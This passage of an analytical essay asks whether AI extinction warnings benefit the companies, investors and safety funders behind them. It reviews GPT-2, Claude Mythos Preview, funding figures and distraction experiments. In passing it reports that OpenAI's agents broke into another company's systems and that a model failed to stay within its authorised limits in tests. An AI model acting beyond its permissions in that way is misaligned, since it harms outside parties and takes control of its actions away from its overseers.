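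The accusers also have interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about regulatory capture, including statements by Andreessen Horowitz and by LeCun, who was then at Meta. Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in many young AI companies, which would benefit if legislators came to see every safety law as a trick by the market leaders. Its complaint may be sincere, and it may even be right about open models. But the firm is also lobbying for rules that suit its investments, which is what it accuses the large laboratories of doing.

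## Do the warnings sell products and attract investors?

The warnings may help AI companies attract investors, but the argument for this relies more on a plausible account of how people react than on measurements of what they buy. The best support for it is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was promoted for the same ability that made it dangerous.

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that customers who hear AI could wipe out civilisation will assume it can handle their work emails. AI companies have spent vast sums, and Serazio thinks they need to be selling the most powerful technology in history to justify the spending. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and writes that the warnings can work as advertising, "intentional or not", even if the risks are real.

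The argument that extinction warnings help sell products is weak, because the warnings mostly concern future systems. Someone choosing an email assistant wants to know what the software does now, and she can find out by trying it.

Investors are a better audience because they buy a share of future profits. In an invented example, an investor sees a 5% chance that a company's technology will transform the economy and make the company worth $10 trillion. Otherwise, she expects it to be worth $200 billion, so her average estimate is $690 billion. After hearing a frightening warning, she raises the chance of transformation to 10%, but she also expects a disaster or a government ban to make the shares worthless in a quarter of those cases. Her estimate still rises, to $930 billion. The warning would lower her estimate only if she expected the shares to become worthless in at least about half of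 those cases. She may also fear that other investors will invest first.

An executive could raise an investor's estimate even more by promising the transformation without mentioning the disaster. But investors hear such promises constantly, and they may find an admission of danger easier to believe because it sounds like a confession.

### Criti-hype

Seymour uses the term "criti-hype" for alarm that repeats a seller's exaggerations. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined it in 2021. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects it with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that Mark Zuckerberg has been selling Meta's investors a "mind-control ray". Doctorow means the exaggerated claim that Meta's technology is extremely good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds therefore repeats the company's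 pitch to investors.

Vinsel was complaining about critics, who usually had nothing to sell. AI executives both sell AI and criticize it, which is why the 2023 extinction statement looked so suspicious. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people who bluff by shouting "hold me back!", but he also told the magazine that most of them meant well.

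A warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates. An accurate warning might help a company's sales just as much, so anyone who uses the label has to show separately that it overstates the danger.

The companies' advertisements give little sign that they expect fear to sell products. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowering entrepreneurs and efficiency. Some show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. He describes AI as deeply unpopular, so the companies have good reason to reassure consumers. They could still be giving investors a different message.

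### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It released a much smaller version instead of the full one, and said it wasn't sure this was the right decision. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam, but didn't mention extinction. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote it, later co-founded Anthropic.

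Many AI researchers thought that OpenAI was trying to create hype when it withheld its GPT-2 model, according to *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out the theory that OpenAI knew a story about dangerous AI would get more coverage and make its safety work seem more valuable. OpenAI had also given journalists access to the model, which looked odd when most researchers couldn't examine it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the release strategy flawed because OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up, whether or not it was right to withhold the model.

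In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) took the danger more seriously. He had helped develop some of the methods behind such models and was sure that people would use GPT-2 for disinformation. But he estimated that anyone with about $100,000 could build an equivalent. He thought withholding it would give everyone a couple of months to prepare, but would hinder small organisations trying to build defences more than it would hinder a foreign government planning to interfere in an election. He didn't know whether OpenAI should release it.

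Outside researchers later found that the model could deceive people. In one Cornell test, 72% of readers judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. A person had picked some of the samples, so the result doesn't reflect the model's output alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

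OpenAI released the full model that November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and Cornell's readers had rated the full model only slightly more credible than the version already available (6.91 versus 6.72 out of 10). This suggests that OpenAI had overestimated the immediate danger. However, the full model hadn't been public before then, so the lack of misuse doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had released it in February.

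OpenAI gained fame from the affair but had no commercial version of GPT-2 to sell. It may have hoped to attract staff, since the announcement ended with a job advertisement. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, but it had its own AI researchers and so had little need of press coverage to judge what GPT-2 could do. OpenAI also lost goodwill among academics and gained only a short delay, because by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

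### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected partners, under a scheme described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The software industry needed time to fix such flaws before similar models became common. As with GPT-2, the reason for limiting access was the risk of misuse, in this case hacking, rather than extinction.

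HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing". He compared Anthropic to someone who announces that he has built a bomb and then offers chosen customers a shelter for $100 million. Quartz (2026), however, reported that Anthropic had committed to giving away up to $100 million in credits for using the model, though free credits can also attract paying customers. Altman also suspected that fear was a convenient way to justify keeping AI in a few hands. But he conceded that companies would have to release some very dangerous models differently, and in September Axios reported that OpenAI was limiting the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

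The technology writer Om Malik objected to the name Mythos. In On my Om's *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), he points out that a mythos is a story people receive without verifying it, and he thinks Anthropic wanted the public to treat its model the same way. The independent developer Simon Willison was more sympathetic and accepted the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who was troubled that a private company now had powerful ways to break into almost every well-known software project.

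Some of Anthropic's partners could check its claims in April, though Malik is right that most people couldn't. Google and Microsoft, which make a leading browser and a leading operating system, could tell whether the reported flaws were real. The partners weren't entirely independent, since Google owned part of Anthropic. In May METR estimated that an early version of the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, which was the limit of what its tests could reliably measure. The result supports Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable but doesn't confirm the number of security flaws.

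Anthropic didn't withhold this level of capability for long. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that it was trying to build them. By October it was offering its most capable models to qualifying security professionals through three tiers of access. It later advertised a successor in *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A company would follow this sequence if it sincerely wanted to wait for safeguards, but also if it wanted to build anticipation for a new product.

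The restriction brought Anthropic publicity and a trial of its model by some of the world's richest companies, including the bank JPMorgan Chase, but Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else for a while. The theory that warnings help sell products fits this case better than it fits extinction warnings. A model that can find flaws in software probably understands software well, so a customer who heard the warning could reasonably conclude that the model would be good at programming.

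### What buyers and investors do

Critics who think danger attracts customers cite a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack, in which warning labels made people more interested in violent television programmes. The usual explanation is reactance, an unpleasant feeling people get when someone threatens their freedom to do something, which may make them want to do it more.

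Bushman (1998), in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, repeated the test with food two years later and found less support for the idea that frightening people helps sell a product. In the study, 360 students rated how much they wanted to taste three kinds of cream cheese and then chose one. A third saw a label with the fat content and a warning from the US Surgeon General about heart disease, a third saw only the fat content, and the rest saw no label.

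Students who saw the warning didn't want the full-fat cheese significantly more than students who saw no label, and they chose it less often. Bushman concludes that warnings may make people want unhealthy products more, but this is based on a comparison with students who saw only the fat content, and even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Neither experiment applies well to AI. The Surgeon General's warning tells people to avoid something, while an AI executive who warns of extinction usually still invites them to use his product, so they have little to rebel against. A person can also reduce their own risk of heart disease partly by eating less fat, but can't escape human extinction by cancelling an AI subscription. More importantly, Serazio's theory doesn't depend on reactance. His theory is that people treat danger as a sign of ability, which an experiment with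 cream cheese can't test.

A better experiment would give business customers the same description of an AI product, with or without a warning about extinction, then ask how capable they thought the product was and what they would pay for it. A third group would read the description with an equally impressive claim that didn't mention danger. Otherwise, the experimenter couldn't tell whether any difference came from fear or just from the suggestion that the product was powerful.

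The investment evidence is hard to interpret because funding and alarm rose at the same time. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that funding for generative AI, which produces text, images and the like, grew almost eightfold after 2022 to $25.2 billion. They write that there is no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the growth. They think a simpler and more plausible explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that rapid development then made people more worried. The order of events fits, since ChatGPT appeared six months before the extinction statement. But they don't test this explanation with data, so they haven't shown that the warnings had no effect.

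Investors also back people who dismiss the danger. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* notes that Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Nvidia has done extremely well while its chief executive mocks the fears. A company doesn't need to predict extinction to attract capital, though doing so may still help.

The fall in AI stocks after Amodei's September essay suggests that warnings don't attract investors. But Amodei was also calling for a slowdown, which would reduce demand for chips and data centres. Anthropic's shares weren't trading yet, so their price couldn't show whether the essay made investors want them more.

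### What caution costs

OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue over safety problems in 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again after further incidents involving its agents. According to Reuters, OpenAI then shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

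These decisions cost OpenAI money, since it still has to pay for staff and computers while it waits, and its customers can go to a rival. They are therefore good evidence that OpenAI took the problems seriously. But its agents had already broken into another company's systems, so it also had lawsuits and angry customers to worry about. A company could pause for these reasons without believing that AI will destroy humanity, so the pauses are weaker evidence that OpenAI's executives believe their warnings about extinction.

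Warnings can also cost a company money in court. If its AI system caused a disaster, the victims' lawyers could quote the chief executive's essays to show that he knew about the danger. A company selling shares also has to disclose serious risks, so Anthropic could hardly leave Amodei's public warnings out of its prospectus. Including them is therefore weak evidence of a sales strategy.

The political risks are harder to estimate. An official at the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The warnings may not have caused the investigation, but they make it harder for the companies to argue that there is nothing to investigate. After an attack on his home, Altman said that doomsday talk didn't help, and he suggested that Anthropic was partly to blame.

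All this makes it hard to believe that the executives invented the danger as a sales pitch. Amodei, for one, was already discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. Serazio's theory is still consistent with this evidence, because it doesn't require anyone to be insincere or every act of caution to be profitable. A company that loses money by shelving a model can still impress investors because it built something it was afraid to release.

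## What do AI-safety groups gain from the warnings?

AI-safety groups gain money, jobs and influence when people take the warnings seriously, and they gain far more now than two years ago. Most are nonprofits with nothing to sell, so the theories about products and share prices don't apply to them. They rely on grants, mostly from a few people who made fortunes in technology.

### Who pays

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says it committed $168 million to AI safety and security research and to building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone.

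The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists eleven funders. Many of its figures are the compiler's best guesses, and its 2025 figure for Coefficient is a little higher than Coefficient's own. These five expect to give the most in 2026:

| Funder | Source of the money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | $400 million | $1 billion |
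| Longview Philanthropy | Rich donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its large stake in OpenAI | nothing | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also makes investments | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |

The eleven funders together gave about $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, though the bulletin counts some money twice. Coefficient accounted for roughly 70% of the 2025 total.

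The Future of Life Institute depends less on yearly grants. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it coins then worth about $665 million on paper. An organisation with that much money can pay its staff next year without using warnings to raise funds.

These sums are large for a research field but small for the AI industry. OpenAI raised $122 billion in its March funding round, nearly 70 times what all eleven funders expect to give in 2026. Tallinn's fund gave away about a third as much in 2025 as donors pledged to Leading the Future, the political fund that opposes state AI laws.

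AI ethics seems to get less money than AI safety, but the figures are poor. ABC News' *Foundations seek to advance AI for good* described a rise in grants for "ethical AI" in 2023, but some of the largest sums it mentioned were for helping scientists and charities use AI. Humanity AI is a better comparison. In October 2025, this group of ten American foundations pledged $500 million over five years for purposes that include protecting workers and democracy. That is about $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what the safety funders gave in 2025. Universities and governments also pay for ethics research, so the real gap may be smaller.

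### How the field recruits

Critics can argue that the warnings may multiply without any new evidence, even if nobody lies. This is a better argument than Eray Özkural's old charge of fraud. A few donors pay for the researchers, the courses that train them and some of the advisers who brief politicians. People who find the danger convincing join the field and advance in it, while people who are unconvinced work elsewhere.

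*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in 2024, supports part of this argument. They call the field an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions to see how it sustains itself. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus club, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and takes a job building language models in the hope of reducing the danger.

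In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, Ahmed said that recruits mostly come from computing, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy, and read the same few books. They post research on forums without peer review, and other members quickly build on it. The community also has its own think tanks and polling organisations, which give journalists and officials figures on how many people fear AI.

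This explains how a belief spreads but doesn't show that it is wrong. Epidemiologists also share beliefs because they read the same textbooks. To find people who do AI-safety work, Ahmed's team also started with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, a charity that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed before his conviction for fraud. People chosen by the same donor were likely to have a lot in common.

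Groupthink is still a risk. Citing Ahmed's study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says the field relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish enough of their work for outsiders to challenge it. Peer review alone might not help much. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that these, too, contained many bold claims with little support.

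### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a more hostile argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). Gebru is an AI-ethics researcher who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Torres is a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The last two matter most for funding. Effective altruists try to work out which uses of money do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the distant future.

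Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the drive to build artificial general intelligence come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people persist among the people building it, who talk about "safety" to evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because it is possible to write safety rules for those.

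The paper is mainly about why people want to build such machines, but it is also relevant to the warnings. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises its argument that utopia and apocalypse are two sides of the same idea. Someone who expects AI to be powerful enough to create paradise will easily believe it could also kill everyone.

Gebru and Torres can document who influenced whom and which donors supported which movements. But this history can't establish that the old prejudices survive or that people use the word "safety" to escape blame, because those are claims about the present. The bundle also includes people who want opposite things. Jaiswal's list of billionaires who fund it includes both Tallinn, who wants speed limits and off-switches for AI, and Marc Andreessen, whose firm pays to defeat politicians who write AI safety laws. A shared ideology wouldn't explain why only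 one of them is alarmed. Globaia, in a digest of the paper, adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideas.

### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics inferred that the fellows were steering politicians towards a focus on extinction risk and towards licensing rules that would suit OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to Open Philanthropy. The funding is documented, but its effect on policy is much harder to show, and Congress never passed a licensing law.

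*DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes an AI and biosecurity researcher who thought that constant repetition was leading Washington to take existential risk for granted. The researcher, who spoke anonymously "to avoid losing funding", complained that people had never stopped to ask whether there was a risk. The complaint about repetition is one person's impression, but the reason for the anonymity is more worrying because it suggests that at least one specialist expected that disagreeing openly could lead to a loss of funding.

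Ahmed told Overthink that the movement uses think tanks and foundations as they were designed to be used, and she doesn't think it has distorted them. Laboratory staff also put money into politics. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 to political campaigns by the end of March 2026, and that they seemed to favour candidates who want stricter rules. Their donations were small compared with the $25 million that political funds concerned with AI had spent on similar races.

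### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, blames the donors for the public's distrust of AI. Eva Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that he described a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He took the figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. She traces more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and concludes that the movement was built from the top down.

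Her total is plausible, since Coefficient alone now expects to commit that much in a year. But such totals can mislead if they mix grants with investments. The Seattle Times' *How the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s crypto empire has disrupted AI* gives a New York Times tally of more than $530 million that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues put into over 70 AI companies, laboratories, think tanks and individuals. At least $500 million of that bought a stake in Anthropic, leaving about $30 million for the other recipients.

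Sacks then infers that the money changed public opinion. His evidence is a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm. But the gap was about as wide around the end of 2021, before ChatGPT, when Ipsos found 78% in China and 35% in the United States. Donors had been funding such groups for years by then, so the money may have had some earlier effect, but Americans became slightly more optimistic while the spending grew. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses rather than extinction. If the money had changed public opinion, people would presumably share the donors' fear of extinction.

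TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* made the more careful charge in 2023 that people who warn of extinction may have reached their views in good faith, but companies with plenty to gain made them prominent. The extinction statement fits, because a nonprofit wrote it and the chief executives' signatures made it front-page news. If the charge is right, it is a reason to question how much attention the warnings deserve, but not the researchers' honesty.

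### What they gave up

The field's founders can't have joined it for the money, because hardly anyone paid for such work when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded in 2000. Ahmed says the community was still fairly small in 2022. Money could be a motive for a graduate who applies for a job today. Coefficient recently gave $160 million to Resolution, a new research organisation, and approved $10 million for a mathematician's institute 12 days after first speaking to him.

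Many safety researchers could earn more at a company. Coefficient encourages its grantees to request money for higher salaries so that they can compete for top talent, which suggests that they pay less than the laboratories. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees will become millionaires when they sell their shares. A machine-learning engineer who works at a nonprofit is probably giving up a lot of money. Others in the field, such as policy analysts and organisers of training courses, may not have the option of working at Anthropic.

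The donors' motives are harder to question than the grantees'. Moskovitz and Tuna give their money away, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes they support. If the danger is imaginary, they have wasted money that could have bought malaria treatment. But they also invested early in Anthropic, so they stood to profit from AI while funding groups that worried about its dangers. A spokesperson told the New York Times that they moved the stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid this conflict.

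MIRI's demands are also hard to explain as a way to raise money. It wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, which would destroy much of the value of companies where former allies now work. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes close ties between AI-safety groups and Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, for example, co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. A group that only wanted income would do better to seek donations from Anthropic's shareholders than to campaign for a halt that would hurt the company.

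### Status, belonging and the next grant

People also want their friends' respect, and working on AI safety now earns them a lot of it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Someone who has won a place there, made friends and moved cities for the work would find it painful to conclude that the danger was small. People in the field also gain standing by recruiting others. *Why field builders need more skin in the game*, written from inside the field, jokes about the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that bringing in two people doubles your impact. It points out that if everyone followed this argument, nobody would do the research.

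Grants create a similar pressure. Under Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a typical grant for AI governance work is $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. A think tank funded on those terms must soon persuade its funder that the problem still deserves money. Small groups feel this pressure most. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case outcomes from AI, wrote in its *Annual review and fundraiser 2025* that it was still looking for $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget.

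Open Philanthropy has tried to reward disagreement. Schukraft (2023) announced the winners of Open Philanthropy's contest for essays that might change its view of the danger, with first prizes of $50,000. The funder also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a tournament in which skilled forecasters thought extinction from AI much less likely than the specialists did. A funder that wanted only alarm would have no reason to do this. But a doubter could win only a one-time prize, while a group that keeps studying the danger can apply for another grant.

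Shared funding also makes sources less independent than they appear. Suppose a voter reads an article in Transformer that quotes a scientist at Redwood Research and cites data from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. She seems to have heard from three independent organisations, but Coefficient funds all of them and is Transformer's main funder. Smith (2026) notes in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it also helped Redwood get started. All three may be right, and Transformer discloses the connection, but their agreement should persuade her less than agreement among three organisations without a common funder.

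Anthropic's flotation has given safety groups a new financial interest. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company matches employees' gifts. If 1% of the founders' money went to AI safety, it would exceed $1 billion, about what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Coefficient says it is already helping organisations grow in case donations on this scale arrive. A group hoping for some of this money has reason to say AI is dangerous enough to need more research, but also reason not to join MIRI in calling for a halt.

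## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Talk of extinction doesn't seem to make the public worry less about the harms AI is already causing. It's harder to tell whether such talk takes money and legislators' time away from addressing those harms, because there is much less evidence.

The accusation of distraction doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Lennard (2026) writes in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people could waste a lot of time guessing what tech executives believe. Whatever they believe, she writes, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risks in public, quotes and discusses a 2023 complaint by the editors of Nature that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

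### The argument and the replies

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from articles like these. Their first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy, where they advocate self-regulation.
- AI companies turn the discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

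The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, reject most of this argument.

Even if the warnings did attract investment, they argue, some of the new money could pay for work on present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues attribute AI executives' prominence to money and power. Tobacco and energy executives have also long dominated policy debates, usually by playing the danger down, and many of the people who signed the 2023 extinction statement had nothing to sell. Money and power explain why legislators listen to executives, but not what the executives choose to talk about. Swoboda and colleagues concede that executives who push for self-regulation could distract from present harms.

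Their evidence about what companies discuss is weaker. One example is from February 2024, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. But any company will talk about a present harm once it has become a scandal. The other is a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to risks. If it did, OpenAI wanted less discussion of every danger, including extinction. Sam Altman's decision to leave extinction out of his 2023 testimony to Congress would have been a better example.

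Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic harm. California and New York have since passed laws on catastrophic risk, so the record is now more mixed. Still, the critics would need to show that a bill on discrimination or surveillance failed because legislators were busy with catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, since attention to one risk doesn't always come at the expense of another. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about present harms might spend her time removing biased and abusive material from the training data, while one worried about extinction might think that wouldn't help. But they deny that anyone has shown that talk of extinction causes significant distraction.

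### What happens to people who read about extinction

The best measurement so far comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

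Participants in three groups each saw five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A fourth group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

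The extinction headlines had an effect. They raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the critics are right, concern about immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. These are the changes in how people rated those immediate harms after reading about extinction:

| What people rated | Scale | Study | Change | Adjusted P |
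|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause the harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Whether AI can cause the harm | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Whether AI can cause the harm | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely the harm is | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely the harm is | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How much the harm would matter | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How much the harm would matter | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

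The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one is statistically significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, is what the critics would predict, though it narrowly misses the threshold for significance. The fall didn't recur in the third study. Judging from the published figures, that study's result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. However, the two studies weren't identical. Half the people in the second were British, and each rated one statement per category, while those in the third rated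 every statement.

People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. Her statement is more cautious than the title of her paper, and much more cautious than *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a forum post that cites the study and says the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

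The caution makes sense, because answers given right after reading five headlines can't show what years of such headlines do. Participants also didn't have to choose between the dangers, since they could rate both a 10. But newspapers have limited space on the front page, and legislative committees have limited days for hearings. Extinction could push bias off the agenda of both even if readers and legislators remained just as worried about bias.

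### Attention from the public and the press

Some campaigners have the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction gets too little response. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who mostly work for organisations that want stronger governance of AI, found that messages about existential risk had not led to sustained public action. They blame this partly on people's reluctance to think about death, and say concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. People can believe a warning without acting on it. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* quotes the data scientist David Shor as saying that 64% of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

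Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT made people more curious about everything to do with AI, and searches about ethics might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Lennard's own examples fit her theory badly. She finds it suspicious that the executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were banning AI from classrooms. This opposition might explain why executives would want a distraction, but it had grown even though they had been warning of extinction for more than three years.

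The September warnings even prompted some coverage of present harms. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* is a long article on military AI that uses Dario Amodei's essay as its starting point. The Nation used Jacob Coxon's resignation to introduce an essay on Israel's use of AI in Gaza. These articles show that a story about extinction can bring a present harm into the news. They don't show how often this happens, and some of these writers would probably have covered the subject anyway.

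Critics and defenders can also both cite the same record. Suppose a legislature holds 10 hearings on AI one year, all about present harms, and 40 the next, half of them about extinction. Critics can point out that the share devoted to present harms fell from 100% to 50%, and defenders that the number doubled. Whether the warnings drew attention from present harms depends on how many hearings on those harms there would have been without them. A researcher could estimate this by comparing legislatures where extinction became a major topic with similar ones where it didn't, and the same method would work for newspapers.

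### Money and legislative time

The critics' case is stronger when it is about budgets and legal duties, because a government can worry about two things at once but can't spend the same money on both. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes this case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema. He says that political energy in the United States, Britain and the European Union centres on speculative future systems.

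O'Sullivan's American example is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Swoboda and colleagues also cite, as evidence that politicians had not forgotten bias, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan grants that the order mentions civil rights, labour and discrimination, but says its most forceful obligations fell on developers of very large models, who had to share technical information with the government.

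He is right that a mention isn't the same as a duty, but the limits of presidential power could also explain the difference. Biden imposed the reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from companies for national defence. He had no comparable power to set new rules for private employers' use of hiring software. That would have required Congress, which had failed for years before ChatGPT to pass a general privacy law, so extinction talk can't explain all of its inaction on present harms. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, including the parts about large models.

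O'Sullivan's British example is better. The government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, with a mandate that he says centres on extreme, hypothetical risks. Its staff and budget could have gone to something else. Swoboda and colleagues defend the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 by comparing it to climate summits, which naturally give priority to global warming over air pollution. The comparison works for a two-day meeting, but a permanent institute has to justify its budget every year. If ministers would otherwise have spent the money on inspecting welfare algorithms, the critics are right that work on present harms lost resources. If they would have spent it on roads, talk of extinction increased the total public work on AI.

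The same question arises for the EU's AI Act. O'Sullivan notes that the Act devotes a section to risks from the most general models, but acknowledges that it also tries to regulate present harms. Negotiators had less time for present harms because they also worked on the risks from general models, but the final law covers both.

### Weapons that obey

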